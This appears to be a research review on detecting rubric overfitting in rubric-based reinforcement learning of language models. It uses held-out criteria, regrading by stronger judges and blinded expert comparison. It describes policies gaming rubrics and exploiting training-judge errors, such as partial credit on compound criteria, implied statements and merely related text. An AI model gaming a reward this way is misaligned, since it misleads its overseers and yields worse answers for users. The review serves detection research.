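# Held-out rubrics and blinded expert comparison for detecting rubric overfitting

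## How a rubric becomes a reward and what overfitting to it means

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as medical advice, scientific explanation or creative writing. For each prompt, an expert, or often another language model, writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that a reader could check the answer against. During training, a second model, the training judge, reads every answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. A formula turns the marks into a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the same model before rubric training is called the base model.

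A score can rise because the answers have improved or because the policy has learned what rubrics tend to list and what the training judge will accept, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

### From a checklist to a number

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer the policy tries. A program can score a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known result, and code by running tests, but neither method works for an answer to a parent's question about a feverish baby. The older solution was to collect many human comparisons between answers and train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting, and that they need a lot of comparison data. A rubric is more structured than a general verdict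 of "better", and it can be used where there is no single right answer.

Developers of large models have begun using rubrics in training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, rule-based checks and test cases work well for tasks that are easy to verify, but for tasks that are hard to verify, the developers replaced the conventional reward model with rubric-guided training data. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also find signs of rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though they note that companies only partly document these practices.

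One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set gives an idea of the material. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis over the first four hours. Applying the right formula carries a weight of 5, and so does recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first carries 4, and interpreting the base deficit carries 2. The training judge marks each such item separately, and the reward is the normalized weighted sum

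$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The mark $c_j(x, y)$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. The result is the training rubric score, the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marks as met.

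The score is a sum in every version, but the way it is calculated varies. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives all criteria equal weight, so the score is the fraction met. Some rubrics also give negative weights to things an answer should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the answer for each unwanted property it lacks and divide by the sum of the absolute weights.

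### Comparing answers to one prompt

Most of this work updates the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives its reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

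Training makes each word of an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of each step keeps the policy from changing too much at once, and many setups also penalize the policy for moving far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, the best one gets a value of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Lowering the top reward to 0.73 leaves all four values unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A single small criterion can therefore steer the update for that prompt as strongly as a large difference would, if it is the only thing separating one answer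 from the others. If all the answers score the same, the rewards give the policy nothing to learn from.

*Rubrics as Rewards* is the standard form of the method. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about as many science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. The policy produced 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. As a baseline, they trained the same model on ratings from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric-trained policy beat that baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

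The larger figure comes from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. The weighted sum, which most later work has adopted, did less well, though it also improved on the base model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, although the physicians' criteria were new to the policy. GPQA-Diamond is scored on picking the right option, without a rubric, so the 7% is stronger evidence than the larger figure.

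### A fever in a five-week-old

An invented case shows how a score can rise while the answer gets worse. A parent writes that a five-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A baby that young with a fever needs immediate medical assessment. The rubric has five criteria whose weights add up to 10.

The short answer tells the parent in three sentences to take the baby to the emergency department now, because fever at this age can mean a serious infection, and to offer feeds as usual on the way. The long answer covers the causes of fever, warning signs, thermometer technique and feeding in nine paragraphs. It ends by suggesting a call to the doctor if the fever persists.

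| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer, training judge's marks | Long answer, correct marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to emergency care now | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains that the fever can mean a serious infection | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Lists warning signs | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains how to recheck the temperature | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Advises the parent to keep feeding the baby | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
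| **Score** | **10** | **0.7** | **1.0** | **0.6** |

The training judge wrongly counted "call the doctor if it persists" as an instruction to seek emergency care. That mark is worth 0.4, enough to put the long answer above the short one. If both answers are in the same group, GRPO makes the long one more likely and the short one less likely. The long answer's advantage is a hollow gain caused by judge error, which a more careful judge using the same rubric would catch.

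Now suppose the policy adds a sentence to the eighth paragraph telling the parent to take the baby to the emergency department now. Earlier paragraphs still recommend a lukewarm bath and a second reading in an hour. The response meets all five criteria, so even a flawless judge has to award 1.0, but a parent who follows the advice in order loses an hour. The higher score doesn't reflect better advice because the rubric is incomplete. It has no criterion for the order of the advice, its length, or harmful suggestions.

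Mahmoud and colleagues call these two causes verifier failure and rubric-design limitations, and they measured both in trained models. They argue that rubrics have gaps because a writer can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Adding a criterion about lukewarm baths would fix this rubric but leave similar gaps in others.

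The weights can cause a similar problem even when every mark is correct. If the five criteria had weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 instead, the original long answer, which never sends the baby to hospital, would earn 0.7 and the short answer 0.6. Some real rubrics have a similar flaw. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 48 rubrics that experts had written for two benchmarks of practical work. In 10 of them, more of the score depended on the requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential.

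Having many criteria can have the same effect as bad weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces part of a training rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, and the criteria on recognizing an emergency account for 59 of that weight. An answer could fail every emergency criterion, satisfy all the others and score 174 out of 233, or about 0.75.

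*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also explains why training would drift toward such answers. If $p_j$ is the probability that the policy satisfies criterion $j$, and $W$ is the total weight, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{w_j}{W} \, p_j$$

Each satisfied criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, $w_j / W$, however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not reliably have, while a reminder to drink enough water takes almost none. If the two have equal weight, the reminder is an easier way to get the same reward. The objective alone doesn't prove that a given training run will lead the model to this shortcut, but GRPO gives it many chances to because it magnifies small reward differences within a group.

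Criterion targeting is behavior that raises the score by satisfying the listed criteria without a matching gain in quality. It need not involve anything like intent, and in a real training run it will usually occur alongside better answers. Even the long answer's warning signs, for example, are useful to a parent. Rubric overfitting is a measured gain in the training rubric score that does not carry over to independent measures of quality.

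### Why unseen prompts do not settle the matter

In most of machine learning, overfitting means that a model has fitted the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The usual safeguard is to test the model on examples kept out of training. Developers test rubric-trained models this way too. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run with 321 training prompts and 81 validation prompts. The developers scored the policy on the validation prompts every five steps, and the score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. This revealed a real deterioration and helped them choose which version to report. They add that their diagnostics cannot rule out other faults in the reward.

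Testing on new prompts can miss overfitting to a rubric because the grading stays the same. The new rubrics usually come from the same writers, or from the same model with the same instructions, and the same judge often applies them. A policy that has learned to add warning signs, thermometer technique and feeding advice to every answer about a sick child will do so on new prompts too, and the rubrics for those prompts will probably list the same things. A judge that accepts a vague mention of a doctor as an emergency referral will also make that mistake on new prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this on test prompts that their policies had not trained on. When they used a weak judge for training, that judge's score on the test prompts kept rising while the score from a panel of stronger judges leveled off.

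The policy has overfitted to the grading. Shan and Shao describe this in statistical terms. Many different rubrics would be reasonable for any one prompt, and the training rubric is a single estimate of what a good answer needs. A policy can fit the quirks of that estimate, just as an ordinary model can fit the quirks of its training examples. Held-out criteria, meaning criteria that never entered the training reward, can change the estimate even on a prompt the policy has already seen, whereas held-out prompts change the question but keep the style of the estimate. In the fever case, one such criterion might be that the first paragraph tells the parent what to do, which the nine-paragraph answer would fail whether or not the prompt was used in training.

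Even then the judge may be the same, so the criteria and the judge need separate attention. In regrading, reference judges score the same answers with the same rubric. These judges are stronger or different models that took no part in training. Grading on held-out criteria, preferably from a rubric by other writers or from other sources, tests whether the gain extends beyond the original list. A rubric-free comparison uses no list of criteria and has a judge choose the better of two answers. In a blinded expert comparison, doctors or other specialists make that choice without knowing which model wrote which answer. Tracking the scores through training can show when the measures diverge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the independent scores peaked and then declined while the training score kept rising.

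## Why an independent measure can reveal criterion targeting

The training rubric score depends on the answers, the criteria and the judge. If an evaluator rescores the same answers with different criteria or a different judge, a real improvement should mostly remain, while a gain that depends on the original criteria or judge should shrink.

### Splitting a gain into parts

Let $G(C, J)$ be the rise in average score from the base model to the trained policy when judge $J$ marks criteria $C$ on a fixed set of prompts. The gain in training rubric score then splits into three parts:

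$$
\begin{aligned}
G(C_{\text{train}}, J_{\text{train}}) ={} & \underbrace{G(C_{\text{train}}, J_{\text{train}}) - G(C_{\text{train}}, J_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{specific to the training judge}} \\
& + \underbrace{G(C_{\text{train}}, J_{\text{ref}}) - G(C_{\text{ind}}, J_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{specific to the listed criteria}} \\
& + \underbrace{G(C_{\text{ind}}, J_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{what remains}}
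\end{aligned}
$$

Here $J_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference judge and $C_{\text{ind}}$ is an independent rubric. The equation always holds because the added terms cancel. We can treat what remains as real improvement only if the reference judge marks accurately and the independent rubric captures quality.

Even with an accurate judge, the remainder can include points that almost any checklist would award, such as those a bloated answer earns for coverage. A comparison without a rubric shows whether the answers have become better or worse overall. It produces a win rate instead of a score, so an evaluator can't subtract it from the other figures.

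The numbers below are invented. All four policies gained 30 points on the training rubric score.

| Invented results | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain: training rubric, training judge | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Gain: training rubric, reference judge | +27 | +12 | +26 | +27 |
| Gain: independent rubric, reference judge | +23 | +9 | +4 | +22 |
| Preferred to the base model, no rubric | 71% | 58% | 52% | 44% |
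| **Specific to the training judge** | **3** | **18** | **4** | **3** |
| **Specific to the listed criteria** | **4** | **3** | **22** | **5** |
| **What remains** | **23** | **9** | **4** | **22** |

Policy A has mostly improved. Policy B got 18 of its 30 points from marks that the reference judge does not confirm. Policy C does satisfy the training criteria, but its scores on criteria from other sources hardly improve. Policy D does well on both rubrics but still loses to the base model in comparisons made without a rubric, so training has probably introduced a fault that neither rubric covers.

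The split depends on whether the rubric or the judge is changed first. Suppose the training judge also scores policy B on the independent rubric and finds a gain of 24 points, where the reference judge found 9. Changing the rubric first then attributes 6 points to the listed criteria and 15 to the training judge, instead of 3 and 18. The order matters when the training judge is more lenient on some criteria than on others. Running all four combinations of judge and rubric shows how large the effect is.

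The two rubrics also need comparable scales. A real improvement may earn fewer points on a much harder rubric, and the shortfall would look like criterion targeting. Scoring a much stronger model's answers on both rubrics gives a rough idea of how many points a real improvement earns on each.

### Precedents in schools and reward models

Criterion targeting is an old problem in schools, where teachers can raise scores on a high-stakes test by drilling the topics and formats it usually contains. The education researcher Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied an American school district that had replaced its standardized test. Scores dropped at first, then climbed over the next few years as teachers and pupils got used to the new test. When the researchers gave some pupils the old test, those pupils scored lower than earlier pupils had when it was the official test. Koretz later proposed building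 unfamiliar audit items into the regular test. If scores rise on the familiar items but not on the audit items, coaching is a likely reason. Held-out criteria apply the same idea to rubrics and, like audit items, must cover the same subject as the familiar ones.

The main precedent for language models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human comparisons were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

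One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and optimizing beyond that point makes the answers worse. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before the decline. Larger policies gained less from the training, but they did not over-optimize more.

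Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. In their theoretical model, the real gain can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons behind the proxy, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the original policy can't raise this ceiling, however high the proxy score goes. The formula applies to learned reward models. A fixed rubric also holds a limited amount of information about quality, so a similar ceiling seems likely, but the theorem doesn't establish one.

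In both experiments the gold reward is correct by definition, whereas a reference judge is another imperfect model. Gao and colleagues warn that their setup might not apply to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with each other.

### What bias and noise can do

Suppose that at training step $t$ an independent measure reads $M_t = Q_t + b_t + e_t$, where $Q_t$ is true quality, $b_t$ the bias of the measure and $e_t$ random error. The change between two steps is

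$$M_t - M_s = (Q_t - Q_s) + (b_t - b_s) + (e_t - e_s)$$

A constant bias in the reference judge cannot make its curve fall while the training score rises. A judge that always scores 10 points too low, for example, only shifts its whole curve down by 10. *Rubric Dropout* relies on this argument, and therefore interprets only the way its two judges' curves separate, not the size of the gap between them.

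The argument fails if the bias changes along with the policy. Suppose the answers grow from 300 to 900 words and their quality rises by 5 points, but the reference judge takes off 2 points for every extra 100 words. The measured score falls by 7 points, so a real improvement looks like overfitting. A judge that favors long answers could instead hide a real decline.

Rubric training can greatly change the style of a model's answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, late answers from the standard training run consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science prompt reached the length limit. The researchers acknowledge that a bias that depends on the answers would invalidate their comparison. They therefore also examined the outputs and the criteria that the training judge had wrongly accepted, and both checks suggested template-like shortcuts.

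Random marking errors have a different effect. If a judge misses a satisfied criterion with probability $a$ and accepts an unsatisfied one with probability $b$, a true pass rate $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1 - a) + (1 - p)b$$

so every gain shrinks by the factor $1 - a - b$. With both error rates at 15%, a real gain of 20 points looks like 14. If the training judge marks more consistently and reports the full 20, the missing 6 points resemble a gain specific to that judge, although the policy has exploited nothing.

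Noise in the training reward can also cause a shortfall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings on average only

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises with the proxy, though, so this kind of noise can't explain the falling gold reward in their experiments. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. A proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, for instance, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

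A decline in the independent measure is therefore stronger evidence of overfitting than a smaller gain, provided the decline exceeds sampling error. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 points, so Policy D's 44% could easily be due to chance. With 2,000, the standard error is about 1 point, and chance would be a poor explanation.

### Errors that judges share

A reference judge can expose a false mark only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose that in the invented table the reference judge repeats a third of the false credit that the training judge gave policy B. The total false credit would then be 27 points, of which the reference judge exposed 18 and counted the other 9 as real improvement. A perfect judge would have found a gain of 3 points on the training rubric, not the 12 that the reference judge found.

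Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A much stronger judge may overrate the small policies trained against it for the same reason.

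Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, their combined verdict carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\bar{\rho}}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

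Newer, more accurate models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

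More independence does not guarantee better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open ones to form a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models alone. A low average correlation between votes can also be misleading. In one test, they changed the reference labels so that judges with a strong position bias (a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears) were wrong together. The majority verdicts became less reliable, yet the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

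These experiments used whole answers or multiple-choice questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined marks on individual criteria in nine human-labeled datasets. It compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted mark and writes no reasoning. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies gave the same wrong mark 94.8% of the time.

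Some of those errors may be legitimate differences of opinion. Where several people labeled the data, they disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items. The raters may also have followed conventions that the criteria did not state. Even so, the results suggest that agreement between a training judge and a reference judge is weak evidence that the marks are right. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one judge must be wrong.

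An independent rubric can share the training rubric's blind spots. If the same model writes both, both may leave out the same danger or require the same unnecessary detail. Holding out part of a single rubric creates another problem, because rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, in which three of the 16 criteria cover, in different words, the age after which the injury becomes rare. If an evaluator holds out eight criteria at random, there is only a one in ten chance that all three are held out. Otherwise, at least one stays in training, and any held-out copies test something the policy was already trained on.

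### Using the same measure too often

An independent measure loses some of its independence each time a developer acts on it. Suppose a run has 30 checkpoints of equal quality, and their held-out scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will on average score about 3 points too high. A developer who picks it and reports the same score will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives the familiar example of testing jelly beans for a link with acne, where one color will eventually show a link if researchers test enough of them.

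A developer may see a poor held-out score, rewrite the training rubric, train again and check the same held-out criteria. After several rounds, the training setup reflects those criteria even though the reward never included them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that ordinary corrections for multiple testing don't cover this case because each new test depends on the results of earlier ones. Its examples of risky reuse include tuning settings and deciding when to stop.

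An algorithm called Thresholdout controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out result with carefully chosen noise added. Because each check reveals so little, the number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too many times.

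The guarantee concerns the chance features of a sample, so it would not correct for a reference judge that overlooks the same things as the training judge, or for an independent rubric with the same omissions as the training rubric. For rubric training, a simpler precaution is to use one set of held-out criteria to choose checkpoints and settings, and to leave another unused until those choices are final.

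### Errors among the best answers

An independent measure also has to be accurate on the right answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring answers do most of the damage. They start from the ideal solution to reward training with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The trained policy produces an answer $y$ with probability proportional to

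$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability, $r(y)$ the proxy reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the $\beta$ in Gao's formula). They put true quality and proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, with the base model's answers spread evenly along both. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with proxy reward $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

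$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

The exponential gives high-scoring answers far more weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of answers by proxy reward receives about 63% of the weight, and the whole bottom half receives less than 1%. A proxy could therefore misrank the bad answers with almost no effect on the result, but the same errors among the top answers would ruin it. With a strong penalty, such as $\beta = 1$, the top tenth receives only about 15%, so errors at the top matter more as the penalty weakens and optimization gets stronger.

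Zhang and colleagues also found that rubrics are less reliable for answers from a stronger model, where, according to the theory, reliability matters most. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for 1,000 prompts and also chose the better of two answers to each prompt without following the rubric scores. When both answers came from a weak base model, the rubric scores picked the same winner 66.2% of the time. When both came from a stronger model, agreement fell to 40.3%. Ties counted as errors, so the rubrics were not necessarily worse than a coin toss and may often have given two good answers the same score. Refining the rubrics on four pairs of excellent answers raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, agreement with human experts could well be lower.

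The same reasoning applies to testing a reference judge. Comparing its judgments with doctors' on a random sample of base-model answers mostly tests it on the kind of answer the policy stops producing during training. The test should concentrate on answers from late in training, especially those the training judge scored near the maximum, and on pairs that the training rubric rates as equal. It should also include excellent answers from other models, because a policy that has drifted toward one template may no longer produce the kind of answer that would show what its usual answers lack.

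## Regrading with stronger judges and judging without a rubric

Errors by the training judge and gaps in the rubric can both inflate a rubric score. To check for judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of stronger models grade the trained policies' answers against the original criteria. To check for gaps in the rubric, they then had the same models compare those answers with the base model's without a rubric.

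### Marking the same answers again

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice in each of two fields, medicine and science, changing only the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is commonly used because it is cheap. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that costs much more to run. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. The medical set had 12,519 training prompts and 1,391 test prompts, and the science set had 19,806 training prompts and 2,201 test prompts.

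The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. The panel and the training judge received the same instructions, answers and criteria. The same formula turned their marks into scores, so the two scores could differ only if the marks did.

The researchers chose the training judges by having several candidates mark the base model's answers to 1,000 prompts per field and comparing the marks with the panel's majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors favored the policy. In science it wrongly accepted 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

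### How much of the new credit is false

A policy can improve and exploit its judge's errors at the same time. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint. The credit is incorrect if all three panel models reject it. The exploitation rate is the incorrect share by weight:

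$$
E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t \cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}
$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria newly credited at checkpoint $t$ across all prompts, $B_t$ is the set that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$.

Suppose the training judge newly accepts four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2. The panel accepts the first, unanimously rejects the second and third, and rejects the fourth by two votes to one. Only unanimous rejections count, so the rate is (3 + 2)/12, or about 42%. If a majority were enough, it would be 7/12, or about 58%.

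| Training judge | Field | Wrong share of accepted criteria before training (estimate) | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 36% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 44% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 18% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The estimates combine each judge's error rates with the panel's score for the base model, which was about 0.25 in medicine and 0.30 in science. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the calculation is 10.3/(25 − 6.8 + 10.3), or about 36%. The estimates are rough, but they show that an error-prone judge gives a lot of false credit before the policy has learned anything about the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ordinary errors would produce about the 39% seen at the start of the weak medical run, so only the rise to 65% is evidence of exploitation.

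Part of that rise could occur without the judge making more errors. The policy writes new answers at every checkpoint, so some criteria go from rejected to accepted by chance. Judges also vary a little. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini marked the same material eight times, and its marks agreed on 97.2% of criteria. Suppose chance changes produce 100 points of newly credited weight per checkpoint, 65 of them wrong. Early in training, real progress adds another 100 points, 10 of them wrong, so 75 of the 200 points are wrong, or 37.5%. Once progress stops, only the chance changes remain and the rate rises to 65%, even though the wrongly credited weight has fallen from 75 points to 65.

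Turnover can't explain the widening gap between the two total scores, though, because chance gains and losses roughly cancel out. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and fell to 0.360 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. So the policy really did improve by the rubric's own standard before false credit became the main source of its rising score from GPT-4o-mini. Its score on HealthBench also peaked midway and then fell. When the researchers repeated this run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored the larger policies higher.

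Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also derived a warning signal from the policy's own word probabilities. *Rubric Dropout* later used only one stronger judge, from another model family.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three groups. The examples below are invented and use the earlier case of the five-week-old with a fever.

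In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a compound criterion. For example, a criterion might require the answer to recommend taking a baby to the emergency department and explain why, and the judge would accept an answer that gave no reason. This violated the judge's explicit instructions, which were to accept a criterion only if every part was met.

In 34.6%, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if it had been stated. For example, if the criterion requires a warning that fever at this age can mean a serious infection, the judge might infer the warning from the advice to go to hospital.

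In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted text that was related to the criterion but didn't meet it. For example, a criterion might require the temperature at which a young baby needs urgent care, and the judge would accept a general paragraph about thermometers.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect basic limits of checking criteria with a language model. The method may have exaggerated the similarity, because GPT-5.4 had to describe each failure without mentioning its subject matter. GPT-5.4 was also told that the training judge had been fooled, so it had no way to report that the panel was wrong.

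*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. A judge that often accepts responses meeting only half of a compound criterion can train the policy to omit the other half.

### Whether the panel is right

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks per field. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies failures, with 100 as a perfect score.

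| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members agree with the experts about as closely as experts agree with one another on similar benchmarks, but so does GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge. When GPT-OSS-120B accepts a criterion and the panel rejects it, these figures give little reason to prefer the panel's verdict, so some of the 15–28% exploitation rate in the strong runs may be legitimate disagreement. The case against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because the experts also found it less accurate.

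The researchers call their rates lower bounds because a split panel counts in the training judge's favor. The rates are lower bounds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right. In *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on individual criteria, verdicts on which four models agreed were right 96.6% of the time. On disputed criteria, accuracy reached only 85.4% even after two reasoning models reviewed the arguments. The criteria behind the exploitation rate fall between these groups, because the panel is unanimous but the training judge disagrees. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family does not eliminate shared errors, so using models from different companies helps less than it might seem.

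The experts in this check marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on different prompts and rubrics. Nobody checked the panel on the long answers that Qwen wrote late in training, where a reference judge most needs to be accurate. That gap matters because when *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges that reason before giving a verdict, even the small Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that misled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

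### The same panel without the rubric

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't detect what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore took the last checkpoint of the strong medical run, where judge error was smallest, and compared its answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. Each panel model saw the question and both answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, and then gave each an overall rating. It did this twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

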